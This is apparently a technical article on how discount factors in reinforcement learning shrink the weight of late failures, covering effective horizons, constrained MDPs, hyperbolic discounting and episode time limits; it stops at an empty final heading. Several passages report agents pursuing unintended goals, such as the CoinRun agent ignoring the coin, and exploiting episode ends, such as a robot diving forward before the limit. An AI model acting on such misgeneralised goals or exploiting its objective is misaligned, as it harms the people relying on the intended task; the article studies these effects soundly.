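# Discounting and late failures in the objectives of reinforcement-learning agents

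## Discounted rewards, horizons and late failures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward is a number that the designers assign to events such as scoring a point in a game, delivering a parcel to the right door or writing code that passes its tests. An action can have consequences long afterwards, so the designers must also decide how much a late reward counts. Most choose discounting, which makes a reward count for less with every step of delay. Losses are negative rewards, so discounting shrinks them too, and a severe loss that comes late enough has almost no effect on the total that the agent learns to maximise.

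### The discounted return

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential decisions from 1950s operations research. An MDP has states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward. The process then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. In a model with finitely many states and actions, a policy can be a table with one action for each state. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that some such policy is always optimal under the standard criteria.

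If r_t is the reward at step t, counting from zero, the discounted return is

Σ γ^t r_t = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training aims at a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible.

Raising γ does not always push an agent's choices steadily in one direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent at a fork can take a branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With γ = 0.9 the return is 0 + 0.9 × 50 − 0.81 × 50 = 4.5. With γ = 0.5 it is 25 − 12.5 = 12.5. Without discounting (γ = 1) the gain and the loss cancel, and the return is 0. The loss counts for less than the gain only because it comes one step later. The best policy takes this branch for middling values of γ. It takes the other branch when γ is very small, because the 50 is too far off to matter, and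 when γ is very large, because the −50 counts almost in full.

### How far a discount factor reaches

The discount weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon in steps. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, offer it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent optimises. The weights fall gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. For γ near one, a reward one effective horizon away still has about 37% of the weight of an immediate reward, and a reward ten effective horizons away has less than one part in 20,000.

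A second measure is the half-life, ln 2/(−ln γ), the number of steps after which the weight has halved. Half of the total weight falls before this point and half after. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) reserves the name "effective horizon" for this quantity and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon", so the "effective horizon" for the same γ can differ by a factor of about 0.7 from one paper to another.

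| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Effective horizon at 30 steps a second | Effective horizon at one step a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 0.3 seconds | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 3.3 seconds | 100 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 33 seconds | 2.7 years |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 5.6 minutes | 27 years |

The last two columns differ so much because a step has no fixed length. It may be a video frame, a word fragment, a call to a piece of software or a day. De Asis and Sutton (2024), in *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many algorithms assume steps of equal duration, although the duration is often the designer's choice and sometimes varies at random. Tallec and colleagues work out how γ must change with step length for a robot or a simulated body. At ten actions a second, γ = 0.99 gives an effective horizon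 of ten seconds. Raising the rate to fifty actions a second without changing γ cuts the horizon to two seconds. To keep it at ten, engineers must replace γ with γ raised to the ratio of the new step length to the old, here 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

Some engineers state the time horizon that their discount factor implies. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, acted once every 0.133 seconds of game time. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives its horizon as that step length divided by 1−γ, where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9993, which looks like almost no discounting, gave a horizon of about three minutes in a game that can last for tens of thousands of steps.

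For agents built on large language models, what counts as a step is less settled. These models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the agents alternate between writing and receiving results from tools or users. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares an MDP in which every token is a step with one in which a step is a whole turn, meaning everything the model writes before the next input. *Let It Flow* (2025) also uses a large unit, a chunk of text that ends in a tool call or the completion of the task, on the grounds that most tokens have no effect outside the model. In a task of 50 turns with 400 tokens each and γ = 0.999, a reward at the end keeps 95% of its weight when seen from the start if discounting is per turn, but only about two billionths if it is per token.

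The choice of unit matters more because the reward in such training often comes only once. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the last token of the run receives the reward and every earlier token receives zero. Some methods avoid the problem within a run. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm that Li and colleagues take as a baseline, turns the final reward into a single score and credits every token in the run with it equally. But none of these schemes gives any weight to what happens after the last step, unless the designers build it into the final reward.

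### Normalised value, long-run average and failure probability

Raw returns are hard to compare across discount factors. A steady reward of 1 per step gives a return of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.9999. Multiplying each return by 1−γ gives 1 in both cases. The normalised discounted value, (1−γ) Σ γ^t r_t, is a weighted average of the reward per step, with weights that sum to one and are largest for the earliest steps.

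The long-run average reward is the limit of the mean reward per step as the length of the run grows without bound. It measures how well the agent does per step once it has run for so long that no opening stretch matters. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that the normalised value approaches the long-run average as γ approaches one.

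Failure probability is the chance that the process ever enters a failure state, or enters one within a stated number of steps. Its definition doesn't involve rewards, and a failure at step 5 counts as much as one at step 5,000.

Three simple processes show how far these measures can part. Each earns 1 per step, and γ is 0.99.

| Process | Normalised value | Long-run average | Failure probability |
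|---|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Breaks for good at step 1,000 and earns 0 from then on | 0.99996 | 0 | 1 |
| Loses 10,000 at step 1,000, then carries on as before | 0.996 | 1 | 1 |

The normalised value is nearly the same for all three. The long-run average reflects the permanent breakdown but not the single disaster, because a finite loss averaged over an endless run is zero per step. An undiscounted average therefore doesn't account for every kind of late failure. Anyone evaluating an agent for late failures has to specify whether they are concerned with the lasting state of the process or the event itself.

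The choice of measure can also change which policy is best. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with three possible first actions. If only the next five steps count, the actions are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the first is best. Under discounting with γ = 0.9, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best. By long-run average, the third is best, at 11 per step. These figures correspond to steady rewards of 2, 10 and 11 that begin after two, five and six steps. With those rewards, the third action is best under discounting for every γ between 10/11 (about 0.91) and one. A policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to one is called Blackwell-optimal.

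### Why designers discount

Kaelbling and colleagues write that the discount factor γ can be interpreted as an interest rate, a probability of living another step, or a mathematical trick to keep an infinite sum finite. These interpretations have very different consequences for late failures.

If γ is read as an interest rate, it expresses a real preference for earlier reward. Money now can earn interest, and Dewanto and Gallagher give the matching rate as (1−γ)/γ per step, about 1% at γ = 0.99. If a step is a day, a reward a year away then keeps under 3% of its weight. A single constant rate also doesn't describe people well. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) cites measurements on humans and animals that do not fit exponential discounting. But if someone does have such a preference, a low weight on late losses reflects what that person wants.

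In the survival reading, the process has a constant probability 1−γ of stopping at each step for reasons outside the agent's control, such as someone switching the robot off or a storm destroying the engine. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process is still running, which has probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total up to the random stop then equals the discounted return, and the effective horizon is the mean lifetime. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant γ describes the stopping wrongly if the chance of stopping depends on the state or on the agent's actions. Many failures worth worrying about do depend on these. The reading also assumes that harm ends when the process does, whereas a chemical spill, for example, continues after the controller that caused it has stopped.

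The remaining reason for discounting is convenience. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists the mathematical advantages. With bounded rewards and γ below one, the return is finite even over an endless run, and the standard update for estimating values is a contraction. This update replaces the estimate for each state with the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, and each pass over the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, a hundred passes leave less than 0.003% of the initial error, but at γ = 0.9999 they guarantee a reduction of only about 1%. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention that designers also use γ to control the variance of the estimates from which a policy learns. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports as a general observation that deep neural networks train more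 stably with γ below 1 than with γ = 1, even when the real objective has no discounting.

Undiscounted sums have problems of their own, so convenience is not the only reason to discount. Hutter describes an agent that can wait as long as it likes to claim a single reward, worth (k−1)/k if claimed at step k. The reward grows slightly with each step the agent waits, so its best plan is to claim at the last step if it knows when that is. If there is no last step, it waits forever and gets nothing.

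Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting artificial when it is part of the solution method rather than the problem. Late failures then get a low weight as a by-product of the arithmetic, without anyone having decided that a disaster next year matters less than one today.

### Training objective, learned goal and judge's measure

What an agent "optimises" can mean three things: the objective engineers use to train it, the goal the trained system acts on, or the measure people use to judge the result.

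Readers can miss discounting if they look only at a paper's stated objective. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the objective for language-model agents as an expected discounted sum of rewards. Li and colleagues define theirs as an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, and introduce the discount factor γ only later, in the formula that estimates how much better or worse an action was than expected.

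The measure used to judge an agent is usually undiscounted. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) give the example of Atari games, where researchers train with a discount factor and then report the ordinary score after five minutes of play. They call the discounted sum the learning metric and the undiscounted score the performance metric. The metric gap is the loss in score from following the policy that is best by the learning metric instead of the one that is best by the performance metric. Better training cannot close this gap, because the definition already assumes that the learning metric has been perfectly optimised.

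They report that the best γ depends on the task. In one of their small grid tasks, where the agent must accept a small loss on the way to a large prize, a high γ narrows the gap. In another, a low γ does better because the policy that is best under a high γ goes for the large, distant prize first and cannot collect the small one within the twelve steps that count.

The goal a trained agent acts on can differ from both. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent appears to pursue when its surroundings change. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned its reward for reaching a coin at the end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*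 (2025) stresses that the reward was correct, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. Experiments in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) show a similar pattern with a simulated mouse. In some training set-ups, it learned to head for the corner where the cheese had usually been, although training never rewarded it for reaching the corner itself.

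*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) describes the general case with a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward in each state met in training. For CoinRun, the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". It can also include goals with different discount factors. If no situation in training requires a choice between a near reward and a distant one, a goal with γ = 0.9 and a goal with γ = 0.999 can lead to the same actions throughout, so the agent's behavior in training doesn't reveal which goal it has. The horizon of the training objective, whether short or long, is thus weak evidence of the trained agent's horizon.

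Calculation can largely settle whether a training objective is the right one for an agent to adopt, but whether the agent adopts it is an empirical question. The calculation comes first because an agent that learned a faulty objective perfectly would still act on the fault. The question is when a discounted objective ranks policies in the same order as a judge who counts late failures in full.

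## How discounting makes a late failure negligible

A discounted objective differs most from an evaluation that counts late failures in full when an action brings a gain soon and a loss much later. Two small models show how large the difference can be. In the first, the loss comes after a fixed delay, and in the second, failure is equally likely at every step.

### A gain now and a loss after a delay

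Suppose an agent can take a shortcut, such as skipping an inspection. The shortcut gains g at once, and with probability p it causes a loss L exactly T steps later. Taking it changes the expected discounted return by

g − p γ^T L

The factor γ^T shrinks towards zero as T grows. For any loss, however large, there is therefore a delay beyond which the gain outweighs it. If the expected loss pL is larger than g, the two balance at

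T = ln(pL/g) / (−ln γ)

For γ near one, −ln γ is close to 1−γ, so this threshold is roughly the effective horizon multiplied by ln(pL/g).

If a shortcut brings an immediate gain of g = 1 and a probability p = 0.01 of a later loss L = 1,000,000, the undiscounted expected loss is 10,000, and an agent that counted it in full would reject the shortcut. But at γ = 0.99, the discounted objective favours the shortcut when the loss is more than about 916 steps away. The threshold rises to about 9,206 steps at γ = 0.999 and 92,099 at γ = 0.9999.

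The threshold grows with the logarithm of the loss L, so a more severe failure raises it very little. At γ = 0.99, a loss 1,000 times larger (a billion instead of a million) adds about 687 steps. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds more than 8,000 steps.

If the shortcut is available at every step, the agent keeps taking it even after the losses begin. With T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the expected loss of 10,000 counts as about 0.43 when the agent chooses, which leaves a net gain of 0.57. From step 1,000 onwards, the agent gains 1 and loses an average of 10,000 at every step. But it can no longer change the choices that caused those losses, and the loss from the next shortcut is again 1,000 steps away. A policy that eventually averages −9,999 per step is therefore optimal under the discounted objective.

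A designer can offset the delay with a larger penalty if the delay has a known limit. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove this for deterministic systems in *Safe Value Functions*, assuming an upper bound T_f on the time from when failure becomes unavoidable to the failure itself. Any penalty above some finite size then makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever it can. But the penalty they prove sufficient grows as 1/γ^T_f, and they warn that it can be "extremely large" for a short-sighted agent.

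Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a similar condition for a deterministic model in which a failed agent pays a cost C at every step from then on:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Here r_min and r_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, and H is the longest possible delay between the point of no return and the failure. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a delay of 10 steps requires a C of just over 0.1, a delay of 1,000 steps about 23,000, and a delay of 10,000 steps about 4 × 10^43. The method is meant for short delays. In the paper's main example, a car needs to look ahead only as far as its stopping distance.

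No single penalty can offset discounting correctly when the delay before failure varies. With γ = 0.99, multiplying the penalty by 1/γ^1000 to offset a delay of 1,000 steps makes it about 23,000 times too large for an immediate failure. An agent that can't avoid all risk of quick failure would then give up much useful work to reduce that risk slightly. Massiani and colleagues add that very large penalties can hamper exploration and make the numerical problem harder to solve.

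### A small hazard at every step

Many failures have no fixed delay. A pump may have the same small chance of bursting in every hour of use. If h is this hazard, the discounted weight of failure is the expected value of γ^t at the step t when failure comes:

Σ γ^t (1−h)^t h = h / (1 − γ(1−h))

For h = 10^-6 and γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.0001. Yet over an endless run the pump bursts with probability 1, after a million steps on average.

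When the hazard h is small and γ is near one, the weight is close to h/(h + 1 − γ). It reaches one half only when 1 − γ is about as small as h, that is, when the effective horizon is about as long as the mean time to failure. The table shows this weight beside the threshold delay from the shortcut example.

| γ | Delay beyond which the shortcut wins (steps) | Weight of failure at h = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
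| 0.99 | 916 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 9,206 | 0.001 |
| 0.9999 | 92,099 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999999 | 9.2 million | 0.5 |

The low weight on a late failure can change a decision, depending on when the agent pays for safety. Suppose a late burst is certain and would cost 1,000,000, but a repair at the start would remove the hazard for good. The repair is worth 1,000,000 without discounting, but only about 100 at γ = 0.99.

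Discounting deters an agent much less from precautions that reduce reward a little at every step. Suppose running the pump at lower pressure removes the hazard but reduces reward by c per step. The expected loss from the hazard is h times the loss, or 1 per step, so an agent with γ = 0.99 will still lower the pressure for any c below about 1. The lost reward and the risk fall on the same steps, so discounting shrinks both equally. An agent therefore neglects a constant hazard mainly when it must give up the reward before the risk begins to fall.

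### The discount factor as a survival chance

Treating γ as the chance of surviving each step can justify a low weight on late losses, but only when outside events determine the chance of stopping and γ matches that chance. The match is often poor. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, which implies a γ of about 0.999998. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, the process would more likely than not stop within three days, which few engineers who choose 0.99 for a plant controller can believe.

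The mismatch is worse when the agent's own actions change the chance of stopping. Suppose outside events stop a machine with probability 1 in 100,000 per step. The machine earns 1 per step when run gently, with no other risk. When run hard, it earns 1.05 per step but also breaks with probability 1 in 1,000 per step. The expected total is 100,000 for gentle running and about 1,040 for hard running. Suppose a designer has seen hard-run machines last about 1,000 steps and so sets γ = 0.999 for every policy. Gentle running then scores 1,000 and hard running 1,050. The ranking is reversed because the single γ discounts the gentle policy's rewards for breakdowns that only the hard policy causes.

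The remedy is to put the hazard into the transition probabilities, as a move to a broken state that some actions make more likely. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention the view that a separate discount is unnecessary because the environment can include such risks. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) covers a case where the chance of termination depends on the costs the agent has accumulated, which amounts to a discount factor that varies with the agent's behaviour. Modelling the hazard this way doesn't help much if a fixed γ is also applied. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the chance of continuing depends on state and action, but the constraint concerns survival at a random time drawn with a fixed γ, so late deaths still count for little.

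### Hyperbolic discounting

A known, constant hazard leads to exponential discounting. If the hazard is constant but unknown, the chance of surviving t steps is an average over all the values the hazard might have. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* builds on a 1998 result by Sozou for the case where belief about the hazard follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The average is then

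1/(1 + kt)

This hyperbolic weight falls far more slowly than an exponential one, because at long delays the average comes almost entirely from the safe cases. With k = 0.01, the hyperbolic weight at 10,000 steps is about 0.0099, whereas the exponential weight 0.99^10,000 is about 2 × 10^-44. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) generalises the formula to gamma-distributed beliefs with parameters α and β, which give the weight 1/(1 + t/β)^α.

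With k = 0.01, the shortcut scores higher only if the loss is at least about a million steps away, compared with 916 steps under γ = 0.99. This threshold grows in proportion to the size of the loss, so a loss 1,000 times larger moves it to about a billion steps.

Under hyperbolic discounting, however, preferences can reverse as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would take $100 at once over $110 the next day. The same reversal can defeat a safety precaution. Suppose an agent with k = 0.01 can take a precaution that reduces its reward by 1 at step 1,000 and avoids an expected loss of 3 at step 1,300. At step 0, the agent discounts the reduction to 0.09 and the loss to 0.21, so it plans to take the precaution. At step 1,000, the reduction counts as 1 and the loss as 0.75, so the agent doesn't take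 it.

Under exponential discounting the ratio of the two weights never changes, so a plan that is best at the start remains best later. Lattimore and Hutter extend a 1955 result by Strotz that no other discount has this property if the weights depend only on the delay from the present. They also show how badly an agent with inconsistent plans can do. Their example agent counts only the next two steps and can always get a slightly larger reward by waiting one more step. At each step it plans to collect at the next, so it never collects anything.

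Discounts that also depend on the agent's age can be consistent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that they are consistent exactly when the weights used at any later time are a constant multiple of the original ones. An agent that treats its own survival as evidence about the hazard satisfies this condition. After it survives s steps, the mean of its belief falls from k to k/(1 + ks), which at step 1,000 is about 0.0009 instead of 0.01. The loss of 3 then counts as about 2.4, and the agent takes the precaution as planned. The reversal comes from applying the original k afresh at every step, which ignores the evidence from having survived.

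Under hyperbolic discounting, a steady reward over an endless run has infinite value. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* avoids this by considering only processes that end. Its method learns separate values for a range of discount factors and combines them in a weighted sum that approximates the hyperbolic value. At long delays, a finite sum of exponentials shrinks as fast as its term with the largest γ, so the agent discounts hyperbolically only up to about the horizon set by that γ.

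The paper's evidence supports hyperbolic discounting but is narrow. In a test called Pathworld, the agent chooses one of several paths, and longer paths have larger rewards but more steps on which it might die. The risk of dying at each step varies between episodes and is hidden from the agent. The hyperbolic estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ tested. One γ picked the right path but misjudged the values of the others. Death in Pathworld forfeits the reward but carries no other penalty, so the test doesn't include a late disaster. On 19 Atari games, agents that acted on hyperbolic values did about as well as agents that learned the same range of values but acted on an exponentially discounted one.

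### Episodes that end before the failure

Training usually runs in episodes, and the environment resets after each one. If an episode ends at step 1,000, a failure that would have come at step 1,001 has zero weight at any γ, including γ = 1.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect with a two-state problem. In the first state, the agent can wait for no reward or jump for a reward of 1. The jump leads into a trap that the agent cannot leave, where it loses 1 at every step. The best policy for an episode of fixed length is to wait until the last step and then jump, because the episode ends before the agent loses anything in the trap. Similarly, a simulated one-legged robot that was rewarded for distance and could observe the time remaining learned to throw itself forward and fall at the end of the episode.

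The remedy depends on why the episode ended. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a widely used software interface for training environments, distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where the episode stops at a time limit set by the experimenter. After a truncation, the learning algorithm can add an estimate of the final state's value to the rewards collected so far. Pardo and colleagues trained the one-legged robot this way in episodes of 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps.

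Hopping is a favourable case because 200 steps include many hops and many possible falls. The estimate can reflect a later failure only if some training episode reached it, or if data from overlapping stretches of the process link the final state to it. Neither condition holds if every episode starts from the beginning and ends before the failure can appear. Even a perfect estimate gives the later loss only its discounted weight.

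The cut-off matters for language-model agents because some of their designers have dropped discounting within the episode. *ProCredit* (2026) uses γ = 1 after finding that γ = 0.95 gave less credit to the early turns of longer runs and so favoured short ones. The change raised the benchmark score by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With γ = 1, every turn has full weight, but if the agent deletes a backup that someone needs a month later, the loss comes after the cut-off and is still left out of the sum.

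### Limits of the argument

The relevant delay is the time between the agent's last chance to prevent the failure and the failure itself. If an agent can skip an inspection today and still repair the machine the day before it breaks, the loss is barely discounted on that day, and even a short-sighted agent has reason to make the repair. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) suggests discounting as a heuristic explanation for trained agents that let nearly all of their bearings run to failure, but discounting alone doesn't explain the neglect at the highest penalties, because those agents could service a bearing just before it failed.

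Early warning signs can also protect against a late failure if they themselves reduce reward. Suppose the shortcut from the first example also causes vibration that reduces output, with an expected loss of 2 after 50 steps. At γ = 0.99 that loss counts as 1.21, more than the gain of 1, so the agent avoids the shortcut however late the disaster would be. The agent avoids it only because of the vibration, so if an engineer fixes the vibration without removing the underlying fault, the shortcut becomes attractive again.

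Some failures also end the agent's future reward, which adds to the loss. If the agent earns 1 per step, losing all reward from the failure onwards is a loss of 1/(1−γ), valued at the time of the failure. At γ = 0.99 this loss is only 100, so a 1% chance of it cannot outweigh an immediate gain of 1, even with no delay. At γ = 0.9999 the loss is 10,000, and a 1% chance of it outweighs the same gain for delays of up to about 46,000 steps. The prospect of losing future reward therefore deters a far-sighted agent much more than a short-sighted one.

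Finally, a deployment may be too short for a late failure to occur. If all the consequences of a 100-step task fall within those 100 steps, then at γ = 0.99 every loss keeps at least 37% of its weight. But the consequences may continue long after the agent stops running. For example, a program that finishes in a minute can leave behind a fault that causes harm years later.

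## Safety constraints and risk aversion under discounting

Designers who worry about rare failures often keep the discounted reward and add a safeguard. They commonly limit how often the agent may fail, or make the agent risk-averse, so that a small chance of a large loss counts for more than its expected value. If the safeguard uses the same discount factor as the reward, it also gives late failures almost no weight.

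### Constrained MDPs

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second signal, a cost c_t at each step, and a limit d on the total cost. The agent maximises its expected discounted return subject to

E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

If the cost is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, the sum measures the discounted time that the agent spends in unsafe states.

A constraint lets the designer state a limit instead of guessing the size of a penalty. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) that no simple formula links a penalty to the failure probability it produces. Too large a penalty can produce a policy that stays safe by never doing its task.

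Their algorithm sets the weight on safety, λ, automatically. It trains the agent on the reward minus λ times the cost, raises λ if the cost exceeds the limit, lowers λ if the cost is below the limit, and repeats. They prove that, for unrestricted policies with bounded rewards, the search over λ reaches the same best value as the constrained problem, provided that some policy keeps the cost strictly below the limit. A discounted constraint therefore acts like a discounted penalty whose size is set by the algorithm. The same λ multiplies the cost at every step, so discounting reduces the weight of late failures just as it does under a fixed penalty.

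### What a discounted constraint limits

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give an exact interpretation of a constraint on discounted cost. In their model, an agent that enters the unsafe states can never leave them, and it incurs a cost of 1 only on the step when it enters. A limit of δ on the discounted cost is then a limit of δ on the probability that the agent fails within a random number of steps.

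To prove this, let F be the step at which failure occurs, with F infinite if it never does. Let N be a random horizon, independent of the run, that takes the value n with probability (1−γ)γ^n. This is a geometric distribution, in which the horizon has the same chance 1−γ of ending at every step. The chance that it reaches step t is

P(N ≥ t) = (1−γ)(γ^t + γ^(t+1) + …) = γ^t

The agent fails within the horizon if it fails at some step t and the horizon reaches that step. Since N is independent of the run,

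P(F ≤ N) = Σ P(F = t) P(N ≥ t) = Σ γ^t P(F = t)

The expected cost at step t is P(F = t), because the agent pays 1 at the step of failure and nothing at any other. The expected discounted cost is therefore also Σ γ^t P(F = t), which completes the proof. (The formula in the paper ends each horizon one step earlier, so its two sides differ by a factor of γ, or 1% at γ = 0.99.)

At γ = 0.99, the random horizon averages 100 steps and has only about a one in 23,000 chance of reaching step 1,000. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows a 1% chance of failure in deployments that typically last about 100 steps. If the hazard is a constant h per step, the discounted weight of failure is h/(1 − γ(1−h)), and the limit allows h up to about 1.01 × 10^-4. At that hazard, the chance of failure is 1% within 100 steps, 9.6% within 1,000 and 64% within 10,000.

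A policy that fails after a fixed delay can meet the constraint more easily. Even one that is certain to fail at step 459 meets it, since 0.99^459 is just below 0.01. In general, a limit δ on the discounted cost guarantees only that the probability of failure by step T is at most δ/γ^T. The table shows what a limit of 0.01 allows over 10,000 steps.

| γ | Highest constant hazard allowed | Failure within 10,000 steps at that hazard | Highest failure probability allowed if the timing is free |
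|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 × 10^-4 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.999 | 1.01 × 10^-5 | 9.6% | 100% |
| 0.9999 | 1.01 × 10^-6 | 1.0% | 2.7% |

A designer who wants a failure probability of at most δ up to step T can tighten the limit to δγ^T. Paternain and colleagues prove that this is sufficient, but only up to T. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the limit becomes 4.3 × 10^-7. The agent must then avoid early failures almost perfectly to be moderately safe late, and there may be no available policy that can do this. Checking the limit by simulation would also take many millions of runs.

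The same caution applies to guarantees stated in discounted terms. Wagener and colleagues' algorithm hands control to a backup policy whenever the learning agent proposes an action that looks too risky compared with what the backup policy would do. Training treats each takeover as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. If training comes within ε of the best possible result, the learned policy's discounted failure cost exceeds the backup policy's by at most ε. At γ = 0.99, an ε of 0.01 would allow a 64% chance of failure within 10,000 steps even if the backup policy never failed.

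### Undiscounted limits on failure

A safety constraint can use a different discount factor from the reward. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the safety cost its own discount factor, γ_risk. The agent learns a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. When this estimate is too high for a proposed action, a separate recovery policy takes over and steers the agent back towards safer states. Episodes end at the first violation, so with γ_risk = 1 the critic's target is the undiscounted probability of ever violating the constraint. The reward can keep a lower γ for stable training.

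The experiments compared the method with five earlier ones on six simulated tasks and on obstacle avoidance with a physical robot. Its trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times as good as the next best method's in simulation, and 3 times as good on the robot. These figures compare whole algorithms, so they do not isolate the effect of γ_risk.

Setting γ_risk to 1 creates two difficulties in endless processes. First, the critic may never correct a bad initial estimate. It learns from a recursion in which the risk in a safe state equals γ_risk times the expected risk in the next state, and with γ_risk = 1, a risk of 1 everywhere also satisfies this recursion, even if the process never fails. Second, if a small hazard is unavoidable, every policy eventually fails, like the pump in the earlier example, and none can meet a risk limit below 1. The designer then has to specify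 a number of steps over which to limit the risk.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a constraint of this kind. The agent must stay safe at every step from 0 to T with probability at least 1−δ. They replace this condition with a discounted cost that standard algorithms can estimate more easily. Let U_t be 1 if the agent is unsafe at step t and 0 otherwise. Each step has an allowance of δ/(T+1), and the discounted sum of U_t may not exceed the discounted sum of the allowances. Their proof is short:

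P(unsafe at some step) ≤ E[Σ U_t] ≤ γ^(−T) E[Σ γ^t U_t] ≤ δκ

where κ = (1−γ^(T+1)) / ((T+1)(1−γ)γ^T)

The first inequality holds because a run that is ever unsafe has at least one unsafe step. The second holds because no weight up to step T is smaller than γ^T, and the third is the constraint itself. At γ = 1, κ equals 1 and the guarantee is exactly δ. Below 1, the failure probability can exceed δ by at most

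δ(κ−1) ≤ δT(1−γ)/(2γ^T)

For a fixed T, this excess is of order δT(1−γ) as γ approaches one. The designer can remove it by dividing the allowance per step by κ, which gives the corrected threshold δγ^T(1−γ)/(1−γ^(T+1)).

The bound is useful only if the effective horizon is long compared with T. With δ = 0.1, 500 steps and γ = 0.9996, it guarantees a failure probability of at most about 0.11. If γ is 0.99 instead, δκ is about 3, so the bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The corrected threshold for γ = 0.99 is about 6.7 × 10^-6 per step instead of 2 × 10^-4.

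The 500 steps and γ = 0.99 come from the paper's humanoid experiments, in which Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 robot to walk, squat and crawl. They used δ = 0.1 and ten-second episodes at 50 actions a second. One safety requirement was to keep the robot's base at least 0.4 metres high while squatting. They also trained a small Crazyflie drone to fly between targets among moving obstacles, with δ = 0.05 and ten-second episodes at 100 actions a second. Their method computes the update from PPO, a standard training algorithm, and changes it if it would violate the estimated constraint. Each training run took about 520 to 790 million simulated steps, and they repeated the runs with five random seeds.

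They plotted the share of episodes with at least one violation over the course of training. In walking, their method produced substantially fewer violations than plain PPO, with similar rewards late in training. In squatting, it was safer than two established constrained algorithms and performed better than one and about as well as the other. PPO with a safety penalty did about as well as the new method, but only if the penalty was well chosen. The learned policies then ran on the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

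The theoretical guarantee guarantees nothing at these settings, so it does not explain the good results. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed, and that the experiments do not meet some of the assumptions. They chose γ below 1 because it worked better in practice. A direct constraint on the whole episode tended to stall learning, possibly because its signal is sparse. The tests cover only failures within ten seconds, so they provide no evidence about later ones.

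### Safety at every step

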